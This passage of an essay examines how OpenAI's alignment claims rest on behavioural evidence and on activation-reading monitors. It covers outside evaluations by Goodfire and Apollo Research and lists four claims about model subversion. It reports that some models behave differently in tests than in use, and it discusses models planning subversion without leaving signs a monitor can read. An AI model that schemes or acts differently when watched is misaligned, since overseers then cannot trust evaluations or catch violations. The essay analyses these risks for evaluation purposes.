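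The alignment claim is the one about internals, but OpenAI supports it mostly with evidence from behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, so the company relies on proxies. Its researchers were surprised to find that models that often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test score can be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's monitoring does use internals, since its classifiers read the model's activations at every word fragment, but it supports a claim about behaviour, namely that somebody will notice a violation and stop it.

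In November OpenAI invited outside evaluators to examine its models alongside its own safety cases. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse internals. Apollo Research will assess four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026):

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
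4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The first claim is about the training process, and the second and third are about behaviour. The fourth is partly about internals, because it requires a model's hidden plans to leave signs that a monitor can read. The second and third depend most on the fourth, because if a model can plan subversion without leaving such signs, finding no subversion in tests or daily use is weak evidence that there was none. An engineer could still assign each claim a failure probability and add them up, but she couldn't treat the second and third as independent confirmation of the fourth.
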